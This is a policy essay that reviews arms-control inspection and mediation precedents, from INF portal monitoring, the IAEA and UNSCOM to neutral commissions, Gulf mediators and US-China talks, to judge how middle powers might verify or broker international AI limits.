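Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each government chose its own inspectors and could station up to 30 of them outside one of the other side's missile plants, day and night, for up to 13 years. On 2 July 1988, 24 Americans arrived at Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city near the Urals, and 21 Soviet inspectors at Magna, Utah, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

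The Americans only had to tell two missiles apart. Votkinsk had built the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still built the SS-25, which it allowed. The missiles had similar first stages, canisters and railcars, but the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres. The inspectors could not enter the plant, but they could patrol its perimeter, weigh and measure any railcar large enough to hold a banned missile, and image its contents. Eight times a year they could also have a canister opened and look inside. At Magna, which had made motors for a banned American missile, Soviet inspectors could stop and measure vehicles leaving the plant. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe inspectors at Votkinsk checking every truck for 13 years and confirming that none carried an SS-20.

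The arrangement nearly broke down once. In early 1990, Soviet officials objected to the American X-ray machine for railcars, partly because of how the Americans stored the recordings. On 1 March the Americans asked to scan a railcar, Soviet officials refused, and the car sat in an American shed for eight days. Soviet officials then removed it and sent out two more without scans, and Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart. Each government sent a delegation to Votkinsk, and after five days of talks they agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without weakening the machine. By the end of March the machine was scanning railcars again, as the Federation of American Scientists recounts.

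A neutral inspector would have had little to add, because the two sides had similar rights at the same time and the people who settled the dispute worked for the governments that could end the treaty. It also helped that the evidence was physical. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that nuclear inspectors can rely on measurements that trained experts can confirm independently, whereas no comparable test can reveal in advance the harm an AI system might do. Inspectors at the gate of a data centre could count the chips going in and out, which would help with a cap on compute, but they could not see what the chips were calculating, and a finished model could be sent out over a network cable.

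### The International Atomic Energy Agency

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953. Soviet leaders were sceptical at first but joined the negotiations that led to its founding in 1957. Both superpowers wanted to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries without helping them build bombs, and Soviet leaders particularly feared a nuclear-armed West Germany.

The agency's authority over a country comes mainly from an agreement that the country signs with it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, every member without nuclear weapons must accept inspections covering all its nuclear material. All but four states belong to the treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation*. The agency employs the inspectors itself. Its director general proposes them and its board of 35 states approves them, but each inspected country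 can refuse individual inspectors. In September 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors.

Much of the inspectors' work is accounting. For each site, they compare what should be there with what is there:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 20 and ships out 15, it should have 105. If inspectors find 103, they have to decide whether the missing 2 kilograms reflect measurement error or theft. Between visits, they rely on cameras and seals. An AI inspectorate could keep similar accounts for chips or hours of computing, but like the nuclear accounts, these would cover only declared sites.

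Iraq exploited that limitation before 1991 by running part of a secret weapons programme at a research centre that IAEA inspectors regularly visited, in buildings they didn't inspect. In response, the agency drew up an additional agreement in 1997 that lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples. Signing it is voluntary, and some of the countries that cause the most concern don't apply it.

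The IAEA mainly inspects states that have no nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the United States and China, each choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection, and their weapons programmes are outside the system. The agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, but it has little experience of checking whether one superpower is keeping a promise to another. Both superpowers backed it largely because it would inspect other countries. They might well support an AI agency on the same terms, to make sure that no third country trained a dangerous model, but that is a different job from verifying limits on themselves.

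In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would certify how countries regulate their most advanced AI, and a separate agreement that would bar uncertified countries from importing the best chips. Belfield thinks this could work because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, whereas each of the nuclear goods under export control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The threat of losing chip imports would be a strong inducement for Brazil or Saudi Arabia, but a weak one for the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and for China, which is already under American export controls.

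Enforcement would also be harder against the two strongest members. When the IAEA's board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it can report the state to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

### How Iran closed its sites

Even a state without nuclear weapons can keep IAEA inspectors out. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined the attack, bombing Iranian enrichment plants. Before the war, the agency estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. It has been unable to verify the whole stock since.

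Another war began on 28 February 2026 and brought more strikes on nuclear facilities. In October the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, called for immediate access, which he described as "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). By 13 November the agency was asking for "incremental steps" towards the inspectors' return, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Iran told the agency that discussions about monitoring could not go ahead while the country faced military threats (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026)).

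At an IAEA board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) that inspectors had still not seen the sites bombed in June 2025. In the previous quarter, they had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that holding Iran responsible for the disruption meant blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster.

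Iran may be hiding uranium, or it may fear that inspectors' reports would help its enemies choose their next targets, or both. The second fear is the security problem in Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control. An inspectorate will struggle to ease that fear when a state on its board has just bombed the sites that inspectors want to visit. EconoTimes reports that Iran also cited an American offer of a reward for nuclear information, which would make any government wary of foreign inspectors.

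### Intelligence work inside the Iraq inspectorate

The UN Special Commission on Iraq (UNSCOM) had more access than the IAEA has ever had in Iran, because Iraq had lost a war. In April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles, and created UNSCOM to make sure that it did. The UN secretary-general appointed the commission's members. Both of its chairmen, Rolf Ekéus of Sweden and then Richard Butler of Australia, came from middle powers. But UNSCOM had few permanent staff, and governments, including the American and British ones, lent it most of its inspectors and kept paying their salaries.

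Inspectors from the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had the legal right to go anywhere in Iraq at any time. Iraqi officials blocked them, moved documents and lied, but UNSCOM still supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agent. The inspectors also traced Iraq's imports of bacterial growth medium, which were far larger than its hospitals could have used, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme.

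UNSCOM needed help from intelligence agencies to find what Iraq was hiding. The United States lent it a U-2 spy plane, and from 1996 inspectors carried equipment to intercept the radio traffic of the Iraqi units moving the evidence. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British aircraft bombed Iraq, and never returned under UNSCOM. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspectors' presence to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications for its own purposes, partly without the knowledge of the commission's leaders. The reports gave Russia, China and France, which already had doubts about the commission, another reason to want it replaced.

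Its successor, set up in December 1999, employed its inspectors as UN staff. Its chairman, the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them any in return. These changes were sensible, but the new commission had less than four months of inspections before the American invasion of 2003, too little time to test them fully.

Reliance on the United States for aircraft, listening equipment and people compromised UNSCOM, even though its leaders came from countries that Iraq had little reason to fear. A coalition of middle powers would run the same risk if its inspectors relied on American satellite pictures to choose which Chinese buildings to visit.

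### Commissions of neutrals in Korea and Vietnam

In two Cold War conflicts, small commissions of less powerful states supervised agreements between enemies. These commissions resembled a middle-power coalition more closely than any other precedent.

The first case followed the Korean War. Under the 1953 armistice, neither side could bring extra troops or weapons into Korea, although each could replace what it already had, one for one. A Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission was to check compliance. The American-led UN Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland as members, and the North Koreans and Chinese nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia (Jonsson 2006, *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC*). "Neutral" meant only that a country's troops had not fought in Korea. Polish and Czechoslovak officers served communist governments allied with one side, and the Americans regarded them as agents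 of Moscow.

The commission had 20 inspection teams. Ten were stationed at official ports of entry, five in the North and five in the South, and the other ten were mobile and could investigate reported violations elsewhere. The commission and each team had equal numbers from the two pairs of countries, and nobody had a casting vote.

The teams saw almost nothing in the North. They had to give two hours' notice, couldn't examine original documents, and checked about four trains a week at one railway station, where the contents always matched the North Korean figures exactly. The head of the Swedish delegation, Sven Grafström, described around 30 people at one inspection looking over boxes of apples and some scrap metal. He thought effective control would need at least a hundred inspection sites on both sides instead of five.

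The mobile teams did no better. In October 1953 the UN Command asked for an inspection of an airfield near the Chinese border, because it had intelligence that North Korea had smuggled in crated fighter planes. The Polish and Czechoslovak members delayed the visit. The team eventually searched the airfield but not the area around it, and found no crates. When the Swiss member asked for the airfield's log, to see whether the planes there had arrived before or after the armistice, the base commander refused. The four countries couldn't agree on what to report and didn't submit a report.

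The southern side was more open at first, but it imposed similar restrictions from April 1954. By 1956 the UN Command was complaining that it had filed 1,969 reports on incoming military equipment, while the North had filed 162 and had never mentioned an aircraft. The American strategist Fred Iklé, whom Jonsson quotes, called the commission "worse than useless" because it did nothing about the northern build-up while inhibiting the American response. In June 1956 the UN Command ended inspections in the South, and the teams withdrew from both halves of the country. A year later the UN Command cancelled the limit on new weapons, shortly after Washington announced that it would send nuclear warheads to South Korea.

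Jonsson relies heavily on Swedish, Swiss and South Korean accounts and so gives little of the Polish and Czechoslovak members' side. But whoever was more to blame, inspectors at five ports of entry could not control a land border with China, and a commission split two against two could not announce a finding that either side disliked. That split let each rival block findings, although Kydd's theory of mediation gives some reason to want a group whose members lean in different directions.

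The neutral countries were also unhappy. By April 1954 a Swedish general on the commission was recommending its abolition, and that December Sweden's UN ambassador complained that a small country was being burdened with a task it could not carry out. Yet Sweden and Switzerland resisted American pressure to walk out, because they thought leaving on American terms would damage their relations with China and the Soviet Union. A government that joins an AI inspectorate may find it similarly hard to leave.

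The commission still exists. After 1957 it no longer restricted either side's rearmament, and both Koreas came to value it as a sign that the armistice was still in force. According to The Korea Times (2015), North Korea ended the Czechoslovak delegation's role in 1993 and forced the Poles out in 1995, after their countries had given up communism, and has since accused the commission of no longer being neutral. Sweden and Switzerland now keep five officers each at the border, and two Polish officers visit about twice a year, the Swedish Armed Forces report. The members' neutral status depended on their governments at home, and when two of those governments changed, one side stopped accepting their delegations.

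The Geneva conference of 1954, which ended France's war in Vietnam, created an International Control Commission of India, Canada and Poland. Canada leaned towards the West and Poland towards the communist side, while non-aligned India took the chair and could break a tie. Most decisions needed only a majority, but the commission had to be unanimous about violations that might restart the war.

The International Control Commission in Vietnam had fixed teams at seven points in the North and seven in the South, and mobile teams that depended on the local authorities for transport and escorts. Its early work went fairly well. For 300 days it watched the two armies move to opposite halves of the country, which both wanted to do anyway. Once the armies had separated, both Vietnamese governments began to obstruct it.

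The Indian chair did make a verdict possible in June 1962, when India and Canada found that North Vietnam was sending men and weapons to support an insurgency in the South. They also found that South Vietnam had in effect formed a military alliance with the United States, which the Geneva agreement forbade. Poland dissented. The report was broadly accurate about both sides, but it changed nothing. The commission could only report to Britain and the Soviet Union, which had chaired the Geneva conference and disagreed about Vietnam. Neither Hanoi nor Washington wanted peace on the 1954 terms.

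Canadian officials also passed some of what they learned in Vietnam to Washington. The Paris agreement of 1973 created a replacement commission, which had Canada, Hungary, Indonesia and Poland as members and required unanimity. Canada left after six months because it saw no point in observing a war it couldn't report on honestly.

These commissions failed, but most inspectors would have failed at supervising armies that expected to fight again. American and Chinese leaders who had just signed an AI limit might have more reason to keep it. The voting problem would remain, though. A commission split evenly between friends of each side may reach no finding. If one country has a casting vote, the decision falls to that country, and both superpowers would try to influence it.

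### The offer to monitor a nuclear test halt

The leaders of six middle powers (Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania), known as the Six-Nation Initiative, had been campaigning for an end to nuclear tests. In October 1985 they wrote to President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to ask for a 12-month halt, and offered to help arrange third-party verification if verification was the obstacle (Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985)).

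The Soviet Union had already stopped testing that August and was urging the United States to do the same. In December the Soviet newspaper Pravda said that Moscow would accept monitoring stations in the six countries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Offer to Open Test Sites*. The same report described American doubts about whether anyone could reliably detect small explosions. These doubts were reasonable, because seismic waves from an underground test weaken with distance and a station in Sweden or India would be far from the Soviet test sites. At a summit in Ixtapa, Mexico, in August 1986, the six went further and offered to send their own experts to the American and Soviet test sites.

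Reagan preferred a direct arrangement with a different aim. In March 1986 he invited Soviet scientists to Nevada to watch an American test and examine a measuring system called CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1986). CORRTEX measures the size of an explosion by how fast the blast crushes a cable buried near the bomb. It could confirm that a test was within the 150-kiloton limit the two countries had agreed in 1974, but it could not verify a complete halt to testing, because it needs an explosion to measure.

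Only the Soviet side therefore wanted the six countries' offer. Reagan had consistently refused to join the Soviet halt (Los Angeles Times' *New A-Test Proposal Sent to Gorbachev*), and his administration maintained that it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable. It had real doubts about verification, but removing them would not have changed its policy. The six countries' inspectors never took up their posts. Washington might likewise reject an offer to verify AI limits if it mainly wanted to keep its lead.

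While the six were waiting, the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, got seismometers into the Soviet Union. It signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in May 1986, and by July American university seismologists were recording at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, roughly 200 kilometres from the main Soviet test site. The project added two more Soviet stations and later set up matching ones near the Nevada test site.

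The scientists chose their own team, subject to visas, and had access to a few agreed places. They found that the region's hard rock carried high-frequency waves well, which would make small explosions easier to detect. But the Soviet government controlled what they could learn. After it resumed nuclear testing in February 1987, it had them switch off the instruments during each test.

The private group had less diplomatic standing than six heads of government and was no more neutral, since its scientists came from one of the rivals. It succeeded because it asked for much less. The first station needed permission only from Moscow, which wanted to show it had nothing to hide, whereas the six leaders' plan required Washington to stop testing. The seismologists also weren't there to judge anyone. Their work removed one argument against in-country monitoring, and in 1988 each government measured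 one test on the other's territory, without inviting the six. Outsiders had helped show that a technique could work, and the rivals then adopted it to inspect each other.

### The seismic experts

Sweden had more success with a slower approach. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal for a group of scientific experts to work out how countries could share seismic data to detect nuclear tests. Governments chose the experts, who included Americans and Soviets and later Chinese scientists. Swedes chaired the group for two decades, first Ulf Ericsson and then Ola Dahlman, and a Norwegian served as its scientific secretary. Both countries had excellent seismologists, and Sweden had learned some of what it knew about nuclear explosions from its own abandoned weapons programme.

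The group had no treaty to verify and no right to enter any country's territory. Each country ran its own stations and sent in the readings. In the group's first large trial, in 1984, more than 30 countries exchanged measurements through the network that weather services use. A second trial in 1991 added recordings of the waves themselves, and a third, from 1995, ran continuously through a data centre near Washington. The trials exposed gaps in coverage and slow analysis, which the experts could fix before any government's security depended on the results.

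Governments had a tested monitoring design to work from when they negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996. The treaty's monitoring system, planned to have 337 facilities, recorded all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. Yet despite twenty years of technical preparation, the treaty has still not entered into force, and neither the United States nor China has had the political will to ratify it.

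The system's staff collect and analyse the data and send everything to all the member states, which decide for themselves whether an event was a nuclear explosion. This avoids one problem that defeated the Korean commission, because no panel of neutrals has to vote on whether a superpower cheated. Both rivals can check the raw recordings and compare them with data from their own instruments.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose copying this for AI with a global network that would gather data on power grids, chip exports and the use of cloud computing. It would send in inspectors automatically when it detected something odd, so that no government had to make an accusation. Middle powers could start building and testing parts of such a network without an agreement between Washington and Beijing. But a training run sends out no signal comparable to the shaking from an underground explosion,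 which reaches other countries whether or not the state responsible cooperates. Satellites can spot a large building and its cooling equipment, but most of the other data would have to come from companies and power grids controlled by the government being checked.

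## The record of hosts and mediators

A middle power that could never get its inspectors into an American or Chinese data centre might still help the two governments agree on AI limits. Researchers have compared hundreds of cases in which third parties mediated between hostile governments. The results are hard to interpret, partly because "mediation" can mean anything from providing a venue for talks to cutting off one side's arms supplies.

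### Four kinds of help

Hosting is the least demanding job. It requires a government that doesn't leak and a location where neither side minds being seen. Carrying messages is harder because the messenger needs quick access to senior people on both sides, secure communications, and the restraint to pass on an insulting message without softening it. If the messenger changes the wording, the recipient can't tell whose views the message contains.

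Drafting terms requires knowledge of the subject. To write a cap on training runs, for instance, a drafter would have to know how a developer could split one large run into several smaller ones, and define the cap to cover this without catching ordinary commercial work. Knowledge of the parties seems to help too. Wiegand, Rowland-Carlin and Keels (2020), in *Third-party knowledge and success in civil war mediation*, studied peace agreements from 1989 to 2005 and found that third parties did better when they knew the combatants and the history of earlier peace efforts.

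A mediator needs wealth or power to offer inducements. In March 1975 the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, failed to get Egypt and Israel to agree on an Israeli withdrawal in Sinai. The United States then refused to sign new arms deals with Israel until September, when Egypt and Israel reached an interim agreement (Lee 2013, *Mediator Impartiality and Mediator Interest*). No middle power could put such pressure on Washington or Beijing. South Korea could threaten to withhold memory chips, but it would hurt its own companies and lose any reputation for neutrality.

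Pressure from mediators seems to work, which is unfortunate for middle powers. *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues, 2006) compared three styles of mediation in international crises from 1918 to 2001: facilitation (hosting and carrying messages), formulation (drafting terms) and manipulation (using rewards and threats). Manipulation had the strongest effect on whether the parties signed a formal agreement and on whether mediation helped to end the crisis. Facilitation did most to reduce tension afterwards. *Mediating International Conflicts* (Bercovitch and Lee) also found that directive strategies were generally more effective in disputes from 1945 to 1995, and that trust in the mediator was particularly important.

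### Whether biased mediators do better

In a 2008 article, Burcu Savun tested Kydd's claim that a side will believe a mediator's advice only if the mediator leans towards that side. According to Lee, Savun used cases in which one state mediated between others by helping them communicate, without drafting terms or offering inducements. She scored the mediator's relationship with each side on past conflicts, trade and alliances, and treated the difference between the two scores as bias. By this measure, a state can count as unbiased if it has close ties to both rivals or no ties to either.

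Savun used a censored probit, a statistical method that jointly estimates whether mediation happens and whether it succeeds. She controlled for the kind of information the mediator could provide, whether the mediator was a major power, the number of deaths and the disputants' systems of government. Biased mediators succeeded more often, as Kydd's model predicts.

Lee objects that Savun left out the more forceful kinds of mediation and treated joint efforts as if each mediator had worked alone. In Lee's own analysis of 294 mediation attempts by states between 1945 and 1999, the best predictor of success was the sum of a mediator's impartiality and its interest in the dispute, so more of one could make up for less of the other. The statistics also gave some support to the idea that interest alone is enough, and Lee relied on a case study of a dispute over Borneo to argue against it.

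The evidence from civil wars is more detailed. Svensson (2009), in *Who Brings Which Peace?*, examined 124 peace agreements from 1989 to 2004. When at least one mediator was biased, the agreement was more likely to include power sharing, security guarantees from a third party or provisions for justice. Svensson argues that neutral mediators mainly want the war to end, so they hurry the parties into a weaker agreement, while biased mediators insist on protection for the side they favor. A middle power that badly wanted credit for an AI treaty might likewise settle for one without proper inspections.

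Which side a mediator favours also matters. In *Research on Bias in Mediation*, a review of his own research, Svensson (2013) reports that mediators who favoured the government were particularly good at getting settlements in internal conflicts from 1989 to 2003. His explanation is that governments fear rebels will exploit any recognition they gain, and rebels can ease that fear by accepting the government's friend as mediator. This result is hard to apply to the United States and China because both are recognised, powerful states.

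Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, argues instead that biased mediators are relatively ineffective, and that the third parties most likely to resolve a dispute are also unlikely to become mediators. Beber's evidence on bias is qualitative, so it can't show how much less effective biased mediators are. But the argument points to a serious weakness in all of these studies, which is that mediators aren't assigned at random.

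Suppose that neutral and biased mediators both settle 80% of easy disputes and 30% of hard ones. If three-quarters of the biased mediators' disputes are easy, but only a quarter of the neutral mediators' are, the biased mediators will settle 67.5% overall and the neutral ones 42.5%. A researcher who compared the totals would find a gap of 25 percentage points, even though bias made no difference. Such a gap could easily arise, since a biased mediator may know when its ally is ready to settle and offer to mediate only then. Savun's and Lee's methods are meant to correct for this selection, but they work best with a variable that affects whether mediation happens and has no other effect on the outcome, and such variables are rare.

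The most useful findings for a coalition are about teams of mediators. In *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, Menninga (2024) reports that almost half of civil war mediation efforts between 1989 and 2005 had more than one mediator. Teams with a friend of each side were more likely to produce an agreement, but only if they were small. Likewise, *Leanings and Dealings*, a study of international organisations that mediated in civil wars from 1975 to 2004, found that organisations whose members supported both sides did better than those whose members had no stake.

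These results seem to conflict with the record of the Korean armistice commission, whose Polish and Czechoslovak members could block anything the Swedes and Swiss wanted to report. The difference is probably that an inspectorate has to reach findings, while a mediating team doesn't have to vote on who is at fault and each member can talk to the government that trusts it. A coalition could therefore use a mixed team to broker an AI limit and still need a different arrangement to verify it.

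### A mediator that follows a known rule

The formal models disagree about bias partly because they describe different mediators. In Kydd's model, the mediator has its own stake in the outcome and can lie. Salamanca (2023), in *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution*, assumes that the mediator follows a rule both sides know, and asks which rule a mediator that favoured one side would choose. The mediator privately questions one side, which holds a secret, then gives a deliberately imprecise recommendation to the other, which has to make a decision.

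Imprecision can help because it weakens the incentive to lie. Suppose one government has had an AI accident, which is equally likely to be minor or severe, and a second government must choose a response on a scale from 0 to 100. The second government wants 0 for a minor accident and 100 for a severe one. The first always wants a response 60 points stronger than the second does, and each government's loss grows with the square of the distance from what it wants. After a minor accident, the first government therefore wants 60. If the second government believed its reports, the truth would bring a response of 0, which is 60 points off, and a lie would bring 100, only 40 points off. The first government therefore always reports a severe accident, so the second ignores the report and chooses 50.

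Now suppose a mediator hears the report in private. It always passes on a report of a minor accident, but passes on a report of a severe one only 75% of the time and otherwise says the accident was minor. When the second government hears "minor", there is a one-in-five chance that the accident was severe, so it chooses 20. After a minor accident, both 20 and 100 are 40 points from what the first government wants, so the first government no longer gains by lying. The second government's average loss falls by 60%. The two governments couldn't do this by talking directly, because the first would never understate a severe accident.

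No government would agree to have a mediator conceal a quarter of severe AI accidents. But a mediator might report less urgent facts less precisely, for example by giving a range for each country's stock of chips. In Salamanca's model, no mediator helps if the side with the secret is too likely to misreport it. When that risk is low but the two sides' interests are far apart, only a mediator that favours the decision-maker is effective, because one that favours the side with the secret protects that side by revealing nothing. Salamanca suggests this may explain why mediators who favoured governments did better than those who favoured rebels.

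### Go-betweens for the United States and Iran

The United States and Iran have had no diplomatic relations since 1980, and they have used three smaller countries in different ways.

Switzerland became the protecting power for the United States in Iran that year, so Swiss diplomats helped American citizens there and carried official messages. In January 2020, hours after an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, Washington sent an encrypted fax to the Swiss embassy in Tehran urging Iran not to escalate. The Swiss ambassador took it to Iran's foreign minister, who responded angrily, and the two governments exchanged more messages over the next few days. Iran fired missiles at bases housing American troops, killing no Americans, and then both sides stopped. The channel probably helped, but each government also had its own reasons to avoid a war.

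An earlier Swiss message was less successful. In May 2003 Tim Guldimann, then the Swiss ambassador to Iran, sent Washington a proposal for wide-ranging talks that he said senior Iranians backed. The Bush administration didn't take it up. Richard Armitage, then deputy secretary of state, later said that officials couldn't tell which parts came from the Iranians and which from the ambassador. But the administration also had little interest in a deal with Iran, so it might have passed on the proposal even without those doubts.

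Algeria did much more in the hostage crisis of 1979–81. It looked after Iran's interests in Washington and had better relations with Iran's revolutionary government than most countries. Lee cites William Zartman and Saadia Touval's argument that this closeness may have helped win American cooperation, because Algeria might be able to get concessions from Iran. Zartman (2008) states more generally, in *Bias, Prenegotiation and Leverage in Mediation*, that a mediator's bias can help as long as the mediator gets the side it favours to agree.

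From November 1980, Algerian officials travelled between the American and Iranian governments, explaining each side's position to the other and questioning what they were told. In January 1981, Algeria issued declarations that the United States and Iran each accepted, so the two enemies didn't have to sign a treaty with each other. Algeria also solved the problem of who would go first. The United States moved almost $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. Once Algeria certified that the 52 hostages had safely left Iran, the bank could release the money.

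The escrow arrangement is the closest of these cases to verification, since Algeria's certification triggered a payment between two enemies. But Algeria only had to confirm that 52 people had left Iran, and they flew out on Algerian planes. A third party could do something similar in an AI deal if the obligation were as easy to observe, such as delivering a certain number of chips. It would be much harder to certify that a government hadn't trained a forbidden model.

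The accords also set up a tribunal in The Hague for financial claims. Each country appointed three members, and three more came from elsewhere. The tribunal was still working more than forty years later. Unlike the Korean commission, it had enough neutral members to break a tie, and it ruled on debts and contracts rather than military secrets.

Oman's main contribution was to bring American and Iranian officials together. Its envoy, Salem al-Ismaily, helped free three American hikers imprisoned in Iran, which gave American officials some evidence that Oman could get results from Iran's government. The two sides met secretly in Oman in July 2012 and again in March 2013, when the American team indicated that a final agreement might allow Iran some uranium enrichment under strict limits. The secret talks moved faster after Hassan Rouhani became Iran's president that August. They produced much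 of the text of the interim nuclear deal that Iran and six powers concluded in November 2013, which led to the full agreement of 2015.

Oman knew both governments and kept their talks secret, but the Americans and Iranians negotiated the nuclear limits themselves, and the International Atomic Energy Agency carried out the inspections. Oman's help couldn't guarantee success in 2025, when it mediated five rounds of talks between the Trump administration and Iran. Israel attacked Iran two days before the sixth round was scheduled.

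### Sweden and Norway between Israel and the Palestinians

Nordic diplomats often serve as mediators. In a book reviewed by Shenghao Zhang, Isak Svensson and Peter Wallensteen argue that what these mediators can do depends partly on their mandates, meaning the authority, goals and freedom of action that outside bodies give them. A coalition working on AI would also need a mandate, and without one from Washington and Beijing it could do little more than make suggestions.

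In 1988 Sweden mediated between the United States and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). The United States refused to talk to the PLO unless it accepted Israel's right to exist and renounced terrorism. The Swedish foreign minister, Sten Andersson, passed proposed wording between the American secretary of state, George Shultz, and the PLO's leader, Yasser Arafat. Arafat's speech to the United Nations on 13 December did not satisfy Shultz. The next day Arafat used the required words at a press conference, and within hours Shultz announced that the United States would open a dialogue with the PLO.

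Norway approached Israel and the PLO directly. In January 1993 two Israeli academics met PLO officials near Oslo, with help from Terje Rød-Larsen, who ran a Norwegian research institute. Israel could disown the academics if the talks became public, and its government sent a senior official only in May, once the talks looked serious. The Norwegians arranged the meetings, looked after the delegates and usually left them to negotiate alone. Later Norway also helped settle the terms. Its foreign minister, Johan Jørgen Holst, spent a night in Stockholm on the telephone to Arafat, with Israel's foreign minister beside him, settling the last disputed wording.

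The September 1993 agreement created a Palestinian authority but left Jerusalem, borders, refugees and Israeli settlements for later. That fits Svensson's view that neutral mediators produce weaker agreements, although the Israelis and Palestinians had their own reasons to postpone these questions. Svensson writes that many people now see the Swedish effort as the more lasting achievement, because it turned the United States from a supporter of one side into a peacemaker.

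The Swedish example suggests that neutral states that can't influence the main parties themselves can help by bringing in someone who can. For AI limits, that might be the companies that build the models, or allies that either government listens to.

A neutral mediator can also look biased. When Norway mediated in Sri Lanka's civil war, it helped the Tamil Tigers set up the organisation they needed to take part in talks, and many Sinhalese concluded that it favoured the rebels, as Svensson recounts. If a coalition gave more technical help to whichever superpower had less experience of testing models for a particular danger, the other might complain of favouritism too.

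### American and Chinese officials in Geneva and Stockholm

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 went badly. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted into politics and trade. There is no public sign that Swiss officials took part in the talks or suggested any terms.

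A more active host might have noticed the mismatch beforehand by asking both governments for their delegation lists and agendas a month ahead. It could then have pointed out that a specialist in model testing would have no counterpart. This preparation requires some technical knowledge but no access to secrets. Both governments could easily allow it, though they could also do it themselves by phone.

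Trade negotiators returned to Geneva on 10 and 11 May 2025, when American tariffs on most Chinese goods had reached 145% and Chinese tariffs on American goods 125%. They met at the residence of the Swiss ambassador to the United Nations and agreed that each side would cut its tariffs by 115 percentage points, with part of the cut lasting an initial 90 days. Their joint statement said that later talks could take place in China, the United States or an agreed third country, and gave the third country no role beyond hosting. In late July the negotiators met at the Swedish government's offices in Stockholm to discuss extending the truce, and on 11 August the two sides extended it for another 90 days.

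Neither host appears to have shaped any of the terms. Each government could set and check the tariff rates for itself, so a neutral expert had nothing to add. Swiss leaders met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in Geneva, but they wanted to talk about tariffs on Swiss goods. Three months later the United States imposed a 39% tariff on Switzerland, so hosting the talks had evidently not earned the country much goodwill.

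The two rounds show that both governments were willing to meet in European countries with close ties to the West, including Sweden, which had joined NATO the year before. But Beijing's willingness to negotiate in Stockholm doesn't mean it would let Swedes inspect a data centre, since a host learns very little.

### The Singapore meeting of AI researchers

On 26 April 2025, Singapore's government brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries to discuss research on AI safety. They included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and academics from MIT, Stanford, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Staff from several countries' AI safety institutes also came. Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua helped plan the meeting, along with Western researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. The meeting is the closest a middle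 power has come so far to brokering an agreement on AI between Americans and Chinese.

The resulting document, the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, appeared on 8 May. It sorts research into three areas. Risk assessment includes ways to measure dangerous abilities and to test models without exposing their developers' secrets. Development covers specifying what a system should do and building it to do so reliably. Control covers monitoring systems in use and keeping the ability to correct or stop them. The document also notes that competitors share an interest in some of this work, including verification methods.

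Singapore did more than host. It chose whom to invite, and the organisers drafted a non-binding text that participants then commented on and revised.

Research priorities are much easier to agree on than limits because a list can grow. If ten groups each propose five topics, the organisers can publish all fifty and satisfy everyone. A cap on training needs a single number, and any number will hurt some developers more than others. No government loses its lead by agreeing that researchers should study how to measure dangerous abilities. Nobody has to check compliance either, because a company that neglects a topic on the list hasn't broken a promise. The participants were also mostly scientists who read each other's papers and didn't have to defend the result to a parliament or an army.

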